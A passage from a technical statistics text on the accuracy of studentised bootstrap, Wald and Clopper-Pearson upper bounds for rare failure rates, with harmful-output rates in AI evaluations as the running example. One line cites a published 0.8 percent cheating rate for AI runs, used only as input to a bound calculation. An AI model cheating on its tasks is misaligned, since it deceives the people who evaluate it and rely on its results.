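If the tester knew the true standard deviation and divided by it instead of by the estimate, the factor 2x² + 1 would become 1 − x², as Decrouez and Hall (2013) state in *Normal approximation and smoothness for sums of means of lattice-valued random variables*.

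At x = −1.645, right skewness lowers the probability of the left tail by 0.029γ/√n if the standard deviation is known, but raises it by 0.110γ/√n if the standard deviation is estimated. Estimating the standard deviation therefore reverses the direction of the error and makes it nearly four times as large.

The reversal happens because low means tend to come with low standard errors. The covariance between the standardised mean and the standardised sample variance is γ/√n. Because of this covariance, dividing the mean by an estimated standard error moves the centre of T from zero to about −γ/(2√n) and changes the skewness from γ/√n to about −2γ/√n. Hesterberg describes t as "twice as skewed in the opposite direction". Substituting the new centre and skewness into the general expansion gives the factor 2x² + 1.

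The formula also explains why normal intervals need very large samples. For exponential data (γ = 2), the correction term at x = −1.96 equals 0.0025, the error Hesterberg's standard allows, when n ≈ 4,600. This is close to his figure of 4,815. He found the same slow improvement in 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon. A normal-theory interval for their mean would be too low in about 3.5 percent of samples instead of the intended 2.5 percent. Reducing that excess to 0.25 percentage points, a tenth of the intended rate, would take about 16 times as many repairs.

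A tester could correct the bound by hand. Solving the expansion for the 5 percent quantile of T and replacing γ with the sample skewness γ̂ gives

U ≈ x̄ + [z + (γ̂/√n)(2z² + 1)/6] × s/√n

For z = 1.645, the multiplier is 1.645 + 1.07γ̂/√n. The studentised bootstrap makes this correction without calculating γ̂ explicitly. The resamples come from a population with skewness γ̂, so T\* has the same expansion as T, with γ̂ in place of γ. Hall's *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals* therefore describes the bootstrap as an empirical version of the Edgeworth correction, with the first term estimated implicitly by simulation. The percentile bootstrap adds only 0.28γ̂/√n to the multiplier, about a quarter of the correction needed.

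In small samples, the terms the formula leaves out can be larger than the one it includes. The five run times have a sample skewness of 1.14, so the formula gives a multiplier of 2.2, but the complete list of resamples gave 5.38.

### Error rates and their conditions

The difference between the expansions of T and T\* is proportional to (γ̂ − γ)/√n. The sample skewness typically differs from the true skewness by order 1/√n, so the expansions differ by order 1/n. The studentised bootstrap therefore has a one-sided coverage error of order 1/n, which is called second-order accuracy, compared with order 1/√n for the normal approximation. Quadrupling n roughly halves the normal approximation's error and reduces the bootstrap's to about a quarter.

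In *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (1988), Hall compared seven bootstrap methods on this basis and judged the studentised bootstrap and BCa the most promising. DiCiccio and Efron credit Hall with showing that both are second-order accurate, and they credit Babu and Singh (1983) with the first proof for the studentised method. For two-sided intervals, the error of the normal approximation is already of order 1/n because the skewness errors at the two ends cancel. He and colleagues note that a symmetric version of the studentised interval reduces the two-sided error to order 1/n², but this does not help with a one-sided bound.

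The theorems require the data to have a sufficiently smooth distribution and enough finite moments, so that extreme values are not too common. *Second-order and bootstrap approximation to Student's t-statistic* (Bloznelis and Putter, 2002) establishes the weakest known conditions, which are that the third moment is finite and the data do not lie on an evenly spaced grid. Under these conditions, the bootstrap's error is smaller than order 1/√n, but guaranteeing an error of order 1/n requires stronger assumptions.

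Bose and Babu (1991), in *Accuracy of the bootstrap approximation*, asked how likely the improvement is in a given sample. Earlier theorems guaranteed it only as the sample size goes to infinity. Bose and Babu proved that the probability of a larger bootstrap error shrinks faster than 1/n, but their theorem on the quantiles of T assumes slightly more than 12 finite moments. Failure indicators are zeros and ones, which have finite moments of every order, so they satisfy the moment conditions but not the smoothness condition.

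### Zeros and ones lie on a grid

The usual smoothness assumption is Cramér's condition, which requires the average of e^(itX) to stay a fixed distance below 1 in absolute value as t grows, where X is one observation and i is the imaginary unit. If X can only be a whole number, e^(itX) equals 1 whenever t is a multiple of 2π, so the condition fails. Failure indicators are lattice data and violate even the weaker condition of Bloznelis and Putter. Singh (1981) proved in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of Efron's Bootstrap* that the bootstrap is more accurate than the normal approximation for a standardised mean, but only for non-lattice data. Bose and Babu state that their bound does not hold for lattice variables.

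The Edgeworth expansion for lattice data has an extra term, which Decrouez and Hall write out for the standardised mean. This term is also of order 1/√n, so it matters as much as skewness, but it jumps up and down as x changes. In the running example, each failure count near x has a probability of about φ(x)/√λ, and the distribution function jumps by that amount at that count. A smooth curve through the middle of the steps is therefore wrong by up to half a jump.

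At λ = 2.645, the Wald bound's coverage drops suddenly from 93 to 74 percent, but the smooth expansion gives 88.2 percent on both sides of the drop.

Resampling does not reproduce these jumps in the right places. If the expected number of failures is 2.6, the observed count can differ from it by −2.6, −1.6, −0.6, 0.4 and so on, but a resample's count always differs from the observed count by a whole number. The two sets of possible differences are offset by a fraction of a failure, and that fraction cannot be determined from the data. Lahiri (1993), in *Bootstrapping the studentized sample mean of lattice variables*, gave an example showing that studentising does not in general improve the bootstrap's rate of accuracy for such data.

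The bootstrap still corrects for skewness when the data lie on a lattice, meaning a set of evenly spaced values. Arcones (2003), in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of the Bootstrap under Arbitrary Resampling Size*, studied the bootstrapped mean without studentising. When each resample is as large as the original sample, the skewness terms cancel for both lattice and non-lattice data, but the discontinuous terms remain for lattice data.

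DiCiccio and Efron give an example with a single Poisson count of 7. The normal upper limit is 11.35, and a formula that approximates BCa raises it to 12.67. An exact calculation that splits the probability of observing exactly 7 between the two sides gives 12.58. Splitting that probability smooths over the jumps between whole-number counts, so the comparison mainly tests the skewness correction, which removes nearly all of the difference between the normal limit and 12.58. A bound with guaranteed coverage must count the whole probability of 7, which raises the exact limit to 13.15.

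The grid matters less in some evaluations that add two failure rates. Decrouez and Hall studied such sums, prompted by quarantine inspections of shipping containers in which officers check some consignments and later recheck a subsample. If the ratio of the two sample sizes approaches an irrational number as the samples grow, the possible values of the sum fill the gaps in the grid, and the discontinuity becomes less important than skewness. For a single failure rate, Lahiri proposed a modified bootstrap that smooths the estimator, and proved that it is second-order correct.

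## Does the proof of accuracy in the extreme tails cover very small failure rates?

Second-order accuracy usually describes bounds at an ordinary level, such as 95 percent. In work published in 2011, Delaigle and colleagues proved that the studentised bootstrap still corrects for skewness when the tail probability α, which is the bound's chance of missing the true value, is as small as one in 100,000. The proof does not extend to very small failure rates, because it assumes that the data come from distributions whose moments stay below a fixed limit. When a model's harmful-output rate p is very low, the moments exceed that limit.

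### Thousands of tests at once

The problem came from genetics, where a gene microarray measures thousands or tens of thousands of genes in each subject, but a study usually has only tens or low hundreds of subjects. Researchers compute a t-ratio for each gene and look for large values. If they test 10,000 inactive genes at the 5 percent level, they get 500 false alarms on average. To hold the chance of even one false alarm to about 10 percent, they have to test each gene at α = 0.1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap…* (Fan, Hall and Yao, 2007) uses this threshold as an example.

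At this level, a small absolute error is not enough. Suppose the true tail probability exceeds the intended one by 0.0001. A 5 percent tail becomes 5.01 percent, which is a negligible change, but a tail of 1 in 100,000 becomes 11 in 100,000, and the study produces eleven times as many false alarms as planned. Researchers therefore need a small relative error, which is the true tail probability divided by the intended one, minus 1.

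A developer who publishes separate bounds for many kinds of harm has the same problem on a smaller scale. For 100 bounds to all hold at once with 95 percent confidence, each can be wrong in only about 0.05 percent of evaluations.

### The skewness factor and its removal

Let γ be the skewness of a single observation and z the normal quantile that matches α. Delaigle and colleagues give the true upper tail of the t-ratio T as

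P(T > z) ≈ α × exp(−z³γ/(3√n))

The relative error of this formula is of order (1 + z)/√n + (1 + z)⁴/n, for z up to a constant multiple of n^(1/4). Reversing the sign of every observation swaps the two tails and changes the sign of γ, so the lower tail is

P(T < −z) ≈ α × exp(+z³γ/(3√n))

This is the tail that decides how often an upper bound is too low.

Skewness moves the quantile of T by about z²γ/(3√n). Far out in a normal tail, moving the threshold by a small amount δ changes the tail probability by a factor of about exp(zδ). Substituting the quantile shift for δ gives the exponent z³γ/(3√n). Because z is cubed, skewness causes a much larger relative error in the far tail. For 1,000 exponential observations, which have γ = 2, the formula raises the lower tail probability from 5 to 5.5 percent, but from 0.1 to 0.19 percent. Delaigle and colleagues describe both normal and bootstrap approximations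 as more effective in the tails than in the middle of the distribution. In this example the absolute error does fall farther out in the tail, from 0.5 to 0.09 percentage points, but the relative error rises from 10 to 86 percent.

Their main theorem replaces the normal quantile z with the bootstrap quantile t̂:

P(T > t̂) = α × [1 + terms of order (1 + z)/√n and (1 + z)⁴/n] + a remainder of order n^(−D)

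The skewness factor disappears because the sample skewness γ̂ shifts t̂ by z²γ̂/(3√n), nearly as far as γ shifts the true quantile. The remainder matters only if α is as small as n^(−D), and D can be arbitrarily large if enough moments of the data are bounded. Whatever the value of D, the proof needs at least slightly more than six bounded moments. For data with exponentially light tails, a companion theorem shows that the remainder is exponentially small.

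The bootstrap therefore stays accurate further into the tail. The normal approximation has a small relative error only while z³ is small compared with √n, so z must stay well below n^(1/6), whereas with the bootstrap z only has to stay well below n^(1/4). Fan and colleagues express the same difference in terms of the number of tests, N. Since α is about 1/N, z is about √(2 log N). Normal calibration then remains accurate as long as log N grows more slowly than n^(1/3), while with the bootstrap log N can grow almost as fast as n^(1/2). If log N grows as fast as n^(1/3), normal quantiles still give the right overall error rate only when the average absolute skewness across the tests tends to zero.

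Dividing by an estimated standard error also makes T robust. The normal approximation for T is accurate up to n^(1/6) if the third moment is finite. For a mean divided by its true standard deviation, a similar range requires almost exponentially light tails, because the fixed denominator does not offset an extreme observation.

The theorem proves little gain at ordinary levels. If α stays at 5 percent while n grows, z is constant, and the permitted relative error of order (1 + z)/√n shrinks no faster than the skewness error that the bootstrap removes. The proven gain is a factor of about z², which is large only in the far tail. Sharper results exist for ordinary levels. Feuerverger, Robinson and Wong (1999), in *On the relative accuracy of certain bootstrap procedures*, proved that the studentised bootstrap has second-order relative accuracy when z stays within a fixed range. Field, Robinson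 and Ronchetti (2006), in *Saddlepoint approximations for multivariate M-estimates with applications to bootstrap accuracy*, extended this to estimates that solve an equation, such as regression coefficients. They found a relative error of order 1/n at fixed z, which grows like z³/n for z up to about n^(1/6). However, they assume a smoothness condition that yes-or-no data violate.

### What the simulations tested

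To check the theory, Delaigle and colleagues drew 200 samples at each of three sizes, n = 50, 100 and 250, from an F distribution with 5 and 5 degrees of freedom, which is strongly skewed and heavy-tailed. For each sample, they plotted the bootstrap estimates of the upper quantiles of T alongside the true and normal quantiles. The bootstrap estimates were closer to the true quantiles than the normal quantiles were, and they improved as n grew. Other F distributions and several Pareto distributions gave similar results.

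An F(5,5) variable has a finite variance but an infinite third moment, so these data violate the theorem's moment conditions. The method still did well, but the plots cover only the upper tail of T, which is the light tail when data are skewed to the right. The heavy lower tail determines an upper bound, and although the theorem applies to both tails, the simulations provide no direct evidence about the lower one.

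The team also tested a method for detecting a few weak signals among 10,000 features, each with 100 observations. The method compares the number of large t-ratios with the number expected by chance. With bootstrap quantiles, the detection statistic behaved much as it would if the true distribution were known. Normal quantiles distorted the statistic and made data sets with and without signals hard to tell apart.

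Field and colleagues simulated count data, which are closer to failure data. They generated 3,000 data sets of 30 Poisson counts, fitted a regression to each, and resampled each data set 100 times. The bootstrap tail probabilities were centred on the exact values of 20, 10, 5 and 1 percent. Few harmful-output evaluations resemble this design, in which a data set contains about 240 events on average and the regression variables are continuous, so the estimates do not lie on a grid.

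### Where heavy tails defeat the bootstrap

Some condition on the tails of the data is unavoidable. Wood (2000), in *Bootstrap relative errors and sub-exponential distributions*, studied the bootstrap for a plain mean, without studentising. He showed that in large samples the resampled mean behaves like the mean of a distribution truncated at the smallest and largest observed values. The truncation hardly matters when the tails are light. When they are heavy, a very large mean most likely comes from one enormous observation, and a resample cannot contain a value that the sample lacks.

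Wood calculated that for lognormal data, whose logarithm is normal with standard deviation τ, the approximation breaks down at about (log n)/(2τ) standard errors. With τ = 1, that is 2.3 standard errors at n = 100 and only 4.6 at n = 10,000. With τ = 2, these distances are halved, so even with 10,000 observations the approximation breaks down at about 2.3 standard errors, which is roughly where the 1 percent point lies.

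Wood's theory left open whether studentising helps, but he included it in a small simulation. For lognormal data with τ = 2 and n = 100, T exceeded 1.645 with probability 0.2 percent, while the median bootstrap estimate of that probability was 1.4 percent. This estimate was seven times too high, but still closer than the normal approximation's 5 percent. Wood concluded that studentising had made matters substantially worse in this case. As in the work of Delaigle and colleagues, this is the upper tail of T, so the result bears on lower confidence bounds.

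Chang, Shao and Zhou (2016), in *Cramér-type moderate deviations for Studentized two-sample U-statistics with applications*, reached a similar limit for comparisons between two groups. Their proof for the bootstrap assumes tails about as light as a normal distribution's, a condition they say "can hardly be weakened in general". They also describe a regularised bootstrap, which sets extreme observations to zero before resampling and needs only six finite moments.

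That remedy would delete every rare failure from the data. The cut-off is of order n^(1/6) or less, and n^(1/6) is about 4.6 for 10,000 outputs. If a tester rescales failure indicators to unit variance, as the theory requires, a failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a value of about 100, far above any cut-off near 4.6.

### Zeros and ones

At a fixed failure rate, failure indicators meet all the conditions of Delaigle and colleagues' theorem. They take only two values, so every moment is finite. The theorem doesn't require smooth data, because its error term of order (1 + z)/√n is large enough to cover the jumps of a distribution on a grid. Hall and Wang (2004), in *Exact convergence rate and leading term in central limit theorem for Student's t statistic*, found that the error is also larger without smoothness at ordinary levels. Their leading term is the skewness correction when the data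 have a finite third moment. The error left after it is of order 1/n for data that satisfy Cramér's smoothness condition and of order 1/√n otherwise.

The difficulty is the common limit on the moments. The theorem describes observations that have been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A failure then has a value of about 1/√p and occurs with probability p, so the m-th moment is about

p × (1/√p)^m = p^(1 − m/2)

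The fourth moment grows like 1/p and the sixth like 1/p², so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 they are about 10,000 and 100 million. For any fixed p, the moments have a finite bound and the theorem holds as n goes to infinity. But no single bound covers a sequence of rates that tends to zero, and the constants implied by "of order" depend on the bound.

Ignoring those constants can make the bound look much more accurate than it is. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the two error terms are 0.026 and 0.005 without their constants, which would suggest that a bootstrap bound misses in about 5.2 percent of evaluations instead of 5. But if p is 1 in 10,000, 37 percent of evaluations contain no failures. Those evaluations have no variation to resample, so their upper bound is zero, which is below p. The true miss rate is therefore at least 37 percent, over seven times the intended rate.

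### The expected number of failures takes the place of n

For rare yes-or-no outcomes, the distribution of the failure count k depends only on λ, and T is approximately (k − λ)/√k. A resample of the data contains a Poisson number of failures with mean k, so the bootstrap distribution depends only on k. The method's error can therefore depend on λ and α but not separately on n. A Poisson count with mean λ is also the sum of λ independent Poisson counts with mean 1, whose moments do not change with p, so the effective sample size is λ rather than n.

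Chang and colleagues provide a rigorous version of this substitution for comparisons of two groups. They write the errors of the skewness-adjusted normal tail in terms of standardised moments. For rare failures, the error terms become (1 + z)/√λ and (1 + z)⁴/λ, and z can be at most a constant multiple of λ^(1/4), where λ is the smaller of the two expected counts.

If two models have the same harmful-output rate and produce the same number of outputs, the two skewness terms in their formula cancel when the models are compared. If one model produces ten times as many outputs as the other, the comparison retains about 86 percent of the skewness that would affect a bound on the smaller sample alone. A normal interval is therefore much better suited to a difference between two equally large samples than to a single rate, though small counts still cause other errors.

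For a single rate, the skewness of one outcome divided by √n is close to 1/√λ, so the lower tail of T becomes

P(T < −z) ≈ α × exp(z³/(3√λ))

The table compares this formula with the exact Poisson probability that the Wald bound is too low.

| Expected failures λ | Intended 5%: formula | Exact | Intended 1%: formula | Exact | Intended 0.1%: formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
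| 32 | 6.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 0.57% | 0.52% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.27% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The formula works well for λ of 100 or more but overstates the problem at λ = 10, especially in the far tail. This fits the theory, because an intended miss rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to z = 3.1, which is above the scale λ^(1/4) = 1.8 at λ = 10. The formula also leaves out some of the skewness error at the 5 percent level, because it keeps only the part that dominates for large z. The full Edgeworth correction from the previous section would give 6.1 percent at λ = 100, so the formula matches the table there only because of a chance agreement with the grid.

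Skewness has a larger effect from left to right in the table, as the error level gets smaller. With 100 expected failures, the Wald bound misses about 1.2 times as often as it should at the 5 percent level and nearly three times as often as it should at the 0.1 percent level.

The theorem's conditions translate in the same way. For the bootstrap's relative error to be small, (1 + z)⁴/λ must be small. The numerator is 49 for a 95 percent bound and 280 for a 99.9 percent bound. These values suggest that the theorem becomes informative at hundreds of expected failures for a 95 percent bound and thousands for a 99.9 percent bound, but they are not thresholds, because nobody has worked out the constants. At a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000, even 500 expected failures would take five million outputs.

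### Skewness against the grid

Removing skewness leaves the jumps between whole-number counts. A single count z standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about φ(z)/√λ, and the tail beyond it has a probability of about φ(z)/z when z is large. Including or excluding one count therefore changes the tail by a relative amount of about z/√λ. The relative skewness error, when it is small, is z³/(3√λ). Dividing one by the other gives

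skewness error / jump between neighbouring counts ≈ z²/3

The ratio does not depend on λ, so skewness becomes the dominant problem only as α gets smaller, however much data there is. The ratio is 0.9 for a 95 percent bound, 1.8 for a 99 percent bound and 3.2 for a 99.9 percent bound.

The same comparison is easier to picture in units of failures. The Edgeworth correction adds (γ̂/√n)(2z² + 1)/6 to the multiplier of the standard error. For rare failures γ̂/√n is about 1/√k, and the standard error is √k failures. The square roots cancel, which leaves the corrected bound

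U ≈ k + z√k + (2z² + 1)/6 failures

At 95 percent confidence, the whole skewness correction is 1.07 failures, whether the tester observed 50 failures or 5,000. That is close to the spacing between possible counts, which is one failure. At 99.9 percent the correction is 3.3 failures, while the spacing is still one.

The next table shows the effect of this correction with 100 expected failures. It uses exact Poisson probabilities and the smooth formula, which the studentised bootstrap approximates when k is large.

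| Intended miss rate | Size of the correction, in failures | Wald bound too low in | Corrected bound too low in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 3.3 | 0.28% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% | 3.8 | 0.20% | 0.04% |

At the 5 percent level, the correction shifts the cut-off by exactly one count, which moves the miss rate from slightly too high to slightly too low. The result depends on where λ falls on the grid. As λ varies around 100, the miss rate ranges from about 5.6 to 6.9 percent for the Wald bound and from about 4.5 to 5.6 percent for the corrected bound. The correction centres the miss rate on roughly 5 percent, but the rate still varies by more than one percentage point. A real bootstrap adds some further irregularity because its resampled counts are also whole numbers.

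The skewness correction clearly improves accuracy in the far tail. Suppose that the developer in the earlier example, with 100 kinds of harm and a tail probability of 0.05 percent for each, runs an independent evaluation of each kind with 100 expected failures. The chance that at least one of the 100 bounds is too low is about 18 percent with Wald bounds and about 4 percent with the skewness correction, which is close to the intended 5 percent. Delaigle and colleagues designed their method for this kind of problem. The evaluations require 10,000 expected failures in total, or 100 million outputs if every category has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

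### A quantile from the same data

The theorem also differs from a confidence bound because Delaigle and colleagues calculate the probability that T exceeds the bootstrap quantile t̂ as though T and t̂ came from independent data sets. They acknowledge this and describe it as the usual way to define the level of a test. Their proof relies on it, because it fixes t̂ and then treats T as unaffected. A tester computes a confidence bound from only one data set, so an evaluation with unusually few failures distorts both T and t̂.

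For rare failures the distortion turns out to be helpful. The lower bootstrap quantile is approximately

t̂ ≈ −z − z²/(3√k)

If t̂ came from a separate evaluation, its k would typically be close to λ. With a single data set, the bound is in danger of missing when k is low, around λ − z√λ. There, 1/√k is larger than 1/√λ by about z/(2λ), so the correction grows by about z³/(6λ), just when the tester needs a higher bound. Using the rule that a shift of δ changes a tail by a factor of exp(zδ), the miss rate falls by a factor of about

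exp(−z⁴/(6λ))

With 100 expected failures, this lowers the miss rate by about 1 percent of its value for a 95 percent bound and 14 percent for a 99.9 percent bound. The effect has the same order, z⁴/λ, as an error the theorem already allows, so sharing the data should not shorten the range over which the method works. A precise calculation would have to include other terms of this order.

The direction is not the same for all data. It depends on whether samples with a low mean tend to have a high or a low sample skewness. For standardised observations, the covariance between the sample mean and the sample skewness is proportional to

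excess kurtosis − 1.5γ²

where the excess kurtosis is the fourth moment minus 3. For rare failures this is about −1/(2p), so a low estimate comes with a high sample skewness and a more generous bound. For exponential data it is exactly zero. For lognormal data with τ = 1 it is about +54. A low estimate then usually means that the sample missed the extreme values, which also makes the data look less skewed than they are, and the bootstrap corrects too little. Severity scores with a long right tail could behave like this even though simple failure counts do not.

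Fan and colleagues proved a result in which T and the quantile come from the same data. The relative error tends to zero over the same range of z, of smaller order than n^(1/4). However, the theorem has a stricter condition because it requires every standardised observation to lie within a fixed bound. A failure has a standardised value of about 1/√p, which exceeds any fixed bound as p tends to zero, so this theorem too applies only to a fixed rate. Their test is also two-sided, so its overall error rate can be right even if one tail has too many errors and the other too few. The theorem therefore does not by itself guarantee the one-sided miss rate of an upper bound.

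## What does the studentised bootstrap return after zero, one, two or ten failures?

When the data are a plain count of failures, a tester can calculate the studentised bootstrap bound exactly, without resampling. The bound can therefore be examined directly for evaluations with zero to ten failures, which the theorems barely cover. The tables in this section are original calculations from the binomial distribution and its Poisson approximation, not published results.

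### The resampled count

Suppose k of the n recorded outputs are failures. Each of the n draws in a resample independently picks a failure with probability k/n, so the number of failures in the resample, K\*, follows a binomial distribution with mean k. In *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion*, Pires and Amado (2008) used this fact to calculate four kinds of percentile bootstrap interval without simulation. They found only one earlier reference to the example in the bootstrap literature.

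They did not study the studentised version, but the same shortcut works for it. The resample's mean is K\*/n and its standard deviation is √((K\*/n)(1 − K\*/n)). Putting both into the definition of T\* gives

T\* = (K\* − k) / √(K\*(1 − K\*/n))

Owen derives an equivalent formula for any data set with only two distinct values. When failures are rare, the factor 1 − K\*/n is almost 1 and K\* approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean k.

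Since T\* rises whenever K\* rises, the 5 percent quantile of T\* comes from the 5 percent quantile of K\*. Let q be the smallest count such that at least a share α of the resamples contain q failures or fewer. Then t\* = (q − k)/√q, and the upper bound, in failures, is

U = k − t\*√k = k + (k − q)√(k/q)

With four failures, about 1.8 percent of the resamples contain no failure and 9.2 percent contain at most one, so q = 1 for a 95 percent bound. Then t\* = −3, and U = 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 failures. In the running example, the bound on the harmful-output rate is 10 in 10,000.

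### Zero and infinity

If an evaluation records no failures, every resample contains only zeros and T\* is 0/0. Owen sets T\* to zero here, but the choice hardly matters because the bound multiplies t\* by a standard error of zero. The interval is therefore the single point zero, as it is for the Wald formula.

If the data contain k ≥ 1 failures, a resample misses all of them with probability (1 − k/n)^n, or about e^(−k), so about 37 percent of resamples contain no failures when k = 1 and 14 percent when k = 2. In these resamples, the numerator of T\* is −k and the denominator is zero. Owen follows a convention from Fisher and Hall (1991), who read "T\* is at most Q" as "the resample's mean exceeds the original mean by at most Q times the resample's standard deviation". When the standard deviation is zero and the resample's mean is below the original mean, this statement is true for every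 Q, however negative, so T\* must be minus infinity.

If more than a share α of the resamples are empty, the quantile t\* is also minus infinity and the upper bound is infinite. Since a rate cannot exceed 1 anyway, the tester learns nothing about the rate from this bound. The bound is finite only if e^(−k) is below α, so k must exceed −ln α. At 95 percent confidence −ln α is 2.996, which the rule of three rounds to 3, so three failures are only just enough.

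| Confidence level | Smallest k with a finite bound | Studentised bound at that k, in failures | Clopper-Pearson bound at that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 97.5% | 4 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| 99% | 5 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| 99.9% | 7 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 38.5 | 27.8 |

The method needs the most failures to return a usable bound in the far tail, where the theory of Delaigle and colleagues predicts the largest gains. The developer with 100 categories of harm, who allows each bound a tail probability of 0.05 percent, would need at least eight failures in every category. The bound would be 100 percent for a category with one to seven failures and zero for a category with none.

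Gray Swan published a cheating rate of 0.8 percent. If that rate came from one cheating run in 125 independent runs, the 95 percent upper bound would be 2.1 percent with the Wald method, 3.7 percent with Clopper-Pearson and 100 percent with the studentised bootstrap.

### The bound for each number of failures

The next table gives one-sided 95 percent bounds as numbers of failures.

| Failures k | Empty resamples | Cut-off count q | Studentised bootstrap | Wald | Clopper-Pearson |
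|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0 | infinite | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14% | 0 | infinite | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.98% | 1 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 3 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 4 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| 9 | 0.01% | 4 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 5 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 17.0 |

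The bootstrap is clearly useful from three failures onwards. Its bound is always above the Wald bound and within 1.3 failures of the exact bound, sometimes above it and sometimes below. At 100 failures the irregularity has almost gone. The bootstrap and the smooth skewness correction both give a bound of 117.5, compared with 116.4 for the Wald bound and 118.1 for the exact bound.

The bounds make no sense as a summary of evidence when there are fewer than three failures. The bound is zero with no failures, 100 percent with one, and 0.065 percent with three. A tester who has found two harmful outputs could get a far lower bound by finding a third.

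Even among the finite bounds, more failures can give a smaller bound. Five failures give 9.7, while four give 10.0. This happens because q has to be a whole number. With four failures, the cut-off resample contains one failure and T\* is −3/√1 = −3. With five, only about 4.0 percent of the resamples contain at most one failure, which is less than the 5 percent needed, so the cut-off moves to two failures and T\* is −3/√2 = −2.1. The smaller multiplier outweighs the increase in the estimate and its standard error.

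At 99 percent confidence, the studentised bounds for five to ten failures are 13.9, 18.2, 16.4, 20.0, 19.4 and 22.8. The bound falls between six and seven failures and again between eight and nine, whereas the exact bounds rise steadily from 13.1 to 20.1.

### Simulation noise at three failures

Most testers will run a bootstrap program instead of using the binomial distribution, and at k = 3 the program's random numbers determine whether the 5 percent quantile is finite. With 10,000 outputs, the probability that a resample contains no failures is 0.9997^10,000, or 4.976 percent, just under the 5 percent limit. In a run of 2,000 resamples, the number with no failures averages 99.5 and typically varies by about 10. If it reaches 100, the quantile is minus infinity.

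With the same data and code, about half of all runs therefore return 6.5 in 10,000 and the other half return 100 percent. Adding resamples helps slowly. The bound is still infinite in more than a third of runs with 100,000 resamples, and in about 14 percent with a million.

The problem is milder at other counts. After nine failures, the cut-off falls at five failures instead of four in about one in six runs of 2,000 resamples, and the method then returns 14.4 instead of 16.5. Calculating the quantile from the binomial distribution removes this noise but not the jumps in the table, which come from the method itself.

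### Coverage

The coverage of these bounds follows from the Poisson probabilities, as it did for the Wald bound. At λ = 7, for instance, the bootstrap bound is below the true value only after no failures, when it is 0, and after three, when it is 6.5.

| Expected failures λ | Counts with a bound that is too low | Coverage | Covered by an infinite bound | Covered by a finite bound | Wald coverage |
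|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.2% | 55.2% | 8.0% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 95.0% | 37.3% | 57.7% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 99.3% | 11.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 7 | 0, 3 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| 9 | 0, 3 | 98.5% | 0.6% | 97.9% | 88.4% |

Judged by coverage alone, the method looks good once the expected number of failures, λ, reaches 3. Between λ = 3 and λ = 15, the lowest coverage is 92.7 percent, which occurs just after λ passes the bound for eight failures.

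But as the columns on the right show, for λ = 3, 5 and 7 the bootstrap has higher coverage than the Wald bound only because some of its bounds are infinite. At λ = 5, both methods cover the true rate whenever the evaluation produces three or more failures. The bootstrap also covers it after one or two failures, but only with an upper bound of 100 percent. A tester could get the same coverage by using the Wald formula and giving no bound after one or two failures.

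This is not true at every λ. At λ = 9, the Wald bound after five failures is 8.7, which is too low, while the bootstrap bound is 9.7, which covers λ. The bootstrap's coverage here is ten percentage points higher, and almost all of that gain comes from finite bounds. The skewness correction therefore starts to help at around six to ten expected failures, although how much depends on where λ falls between the jumps.

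At one expected failure, or a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000 in the running example, the method is close to useless. It returns zero in 37 percent of evaluations, infinity in 55 percent and a finite positive bound in the remaining 8 percent. A tester who treated the infinite bounds as failed calculations and published only the finite ones would make things much worse, because 82 percent of the published bounds would be zero. As the expected number of failures rises above one, the chance of an infinite bound stays above 5 percent until that number reaches about 6.3, which takes 63,000 outputs at this rate.

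### Programs that drop undefined resamples

Few programs would print an infinite bound in this situation. Division by zero usually produces a special value that later steps have to handle, and they commonly leave it out. The boot package (Canty, Ripley and Brazzale, 2025), one of R's recommended packages, removes every non-finite value of T\* before looking up a quantile and does not report how many it removed.

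For failure counts, the removed values are exactly the empty resamples, which carry the information that the bound should be very high. After one failure, dropping them leaves only resamples with K\* of 1 or more. About 58 percent of these contain exactly one failure, for which T\* is zero, and none has a lower value. The 5 percent quantile of T\* is therefore zero, and the upper bound is

U = 1 − 0 × 1 = 1 failure

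This bound equals the estimate. The tester has found one harmful output in 10,000 and reports, with supposedly 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The correct studentised bound is infinite, and the exact bound is 4.7 in 10,000.

After two failures, the lowest remaining value of T\* is −1, which occurs in 31 percent of the remaining resamples, and the bound is 2 + √2 = 3.4 failures. The bounds after one and two failures are both below the corresponding Wald bounds of 2.6 and 4.3, so the method lowers the Wald bound when it is meant to raise it. From three failures onwards, dropping the empty resamples does not change the 95 percent bound.

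With two expected failures (λ = 2), the bound is too low whenever the evaluation produces none or one, so it covers the true rate in only 59 percent of evaluations, compared with 86 percent for the Wald bound. At λ = 3, 5 and 7, coverage falls back to exactly the Wald figures of 80.1, 87.5 and 91.8 percent. Readers also can't tell from a bound of 1 in 10,000 that anything has gone wrong, as they could from an infinite bound.

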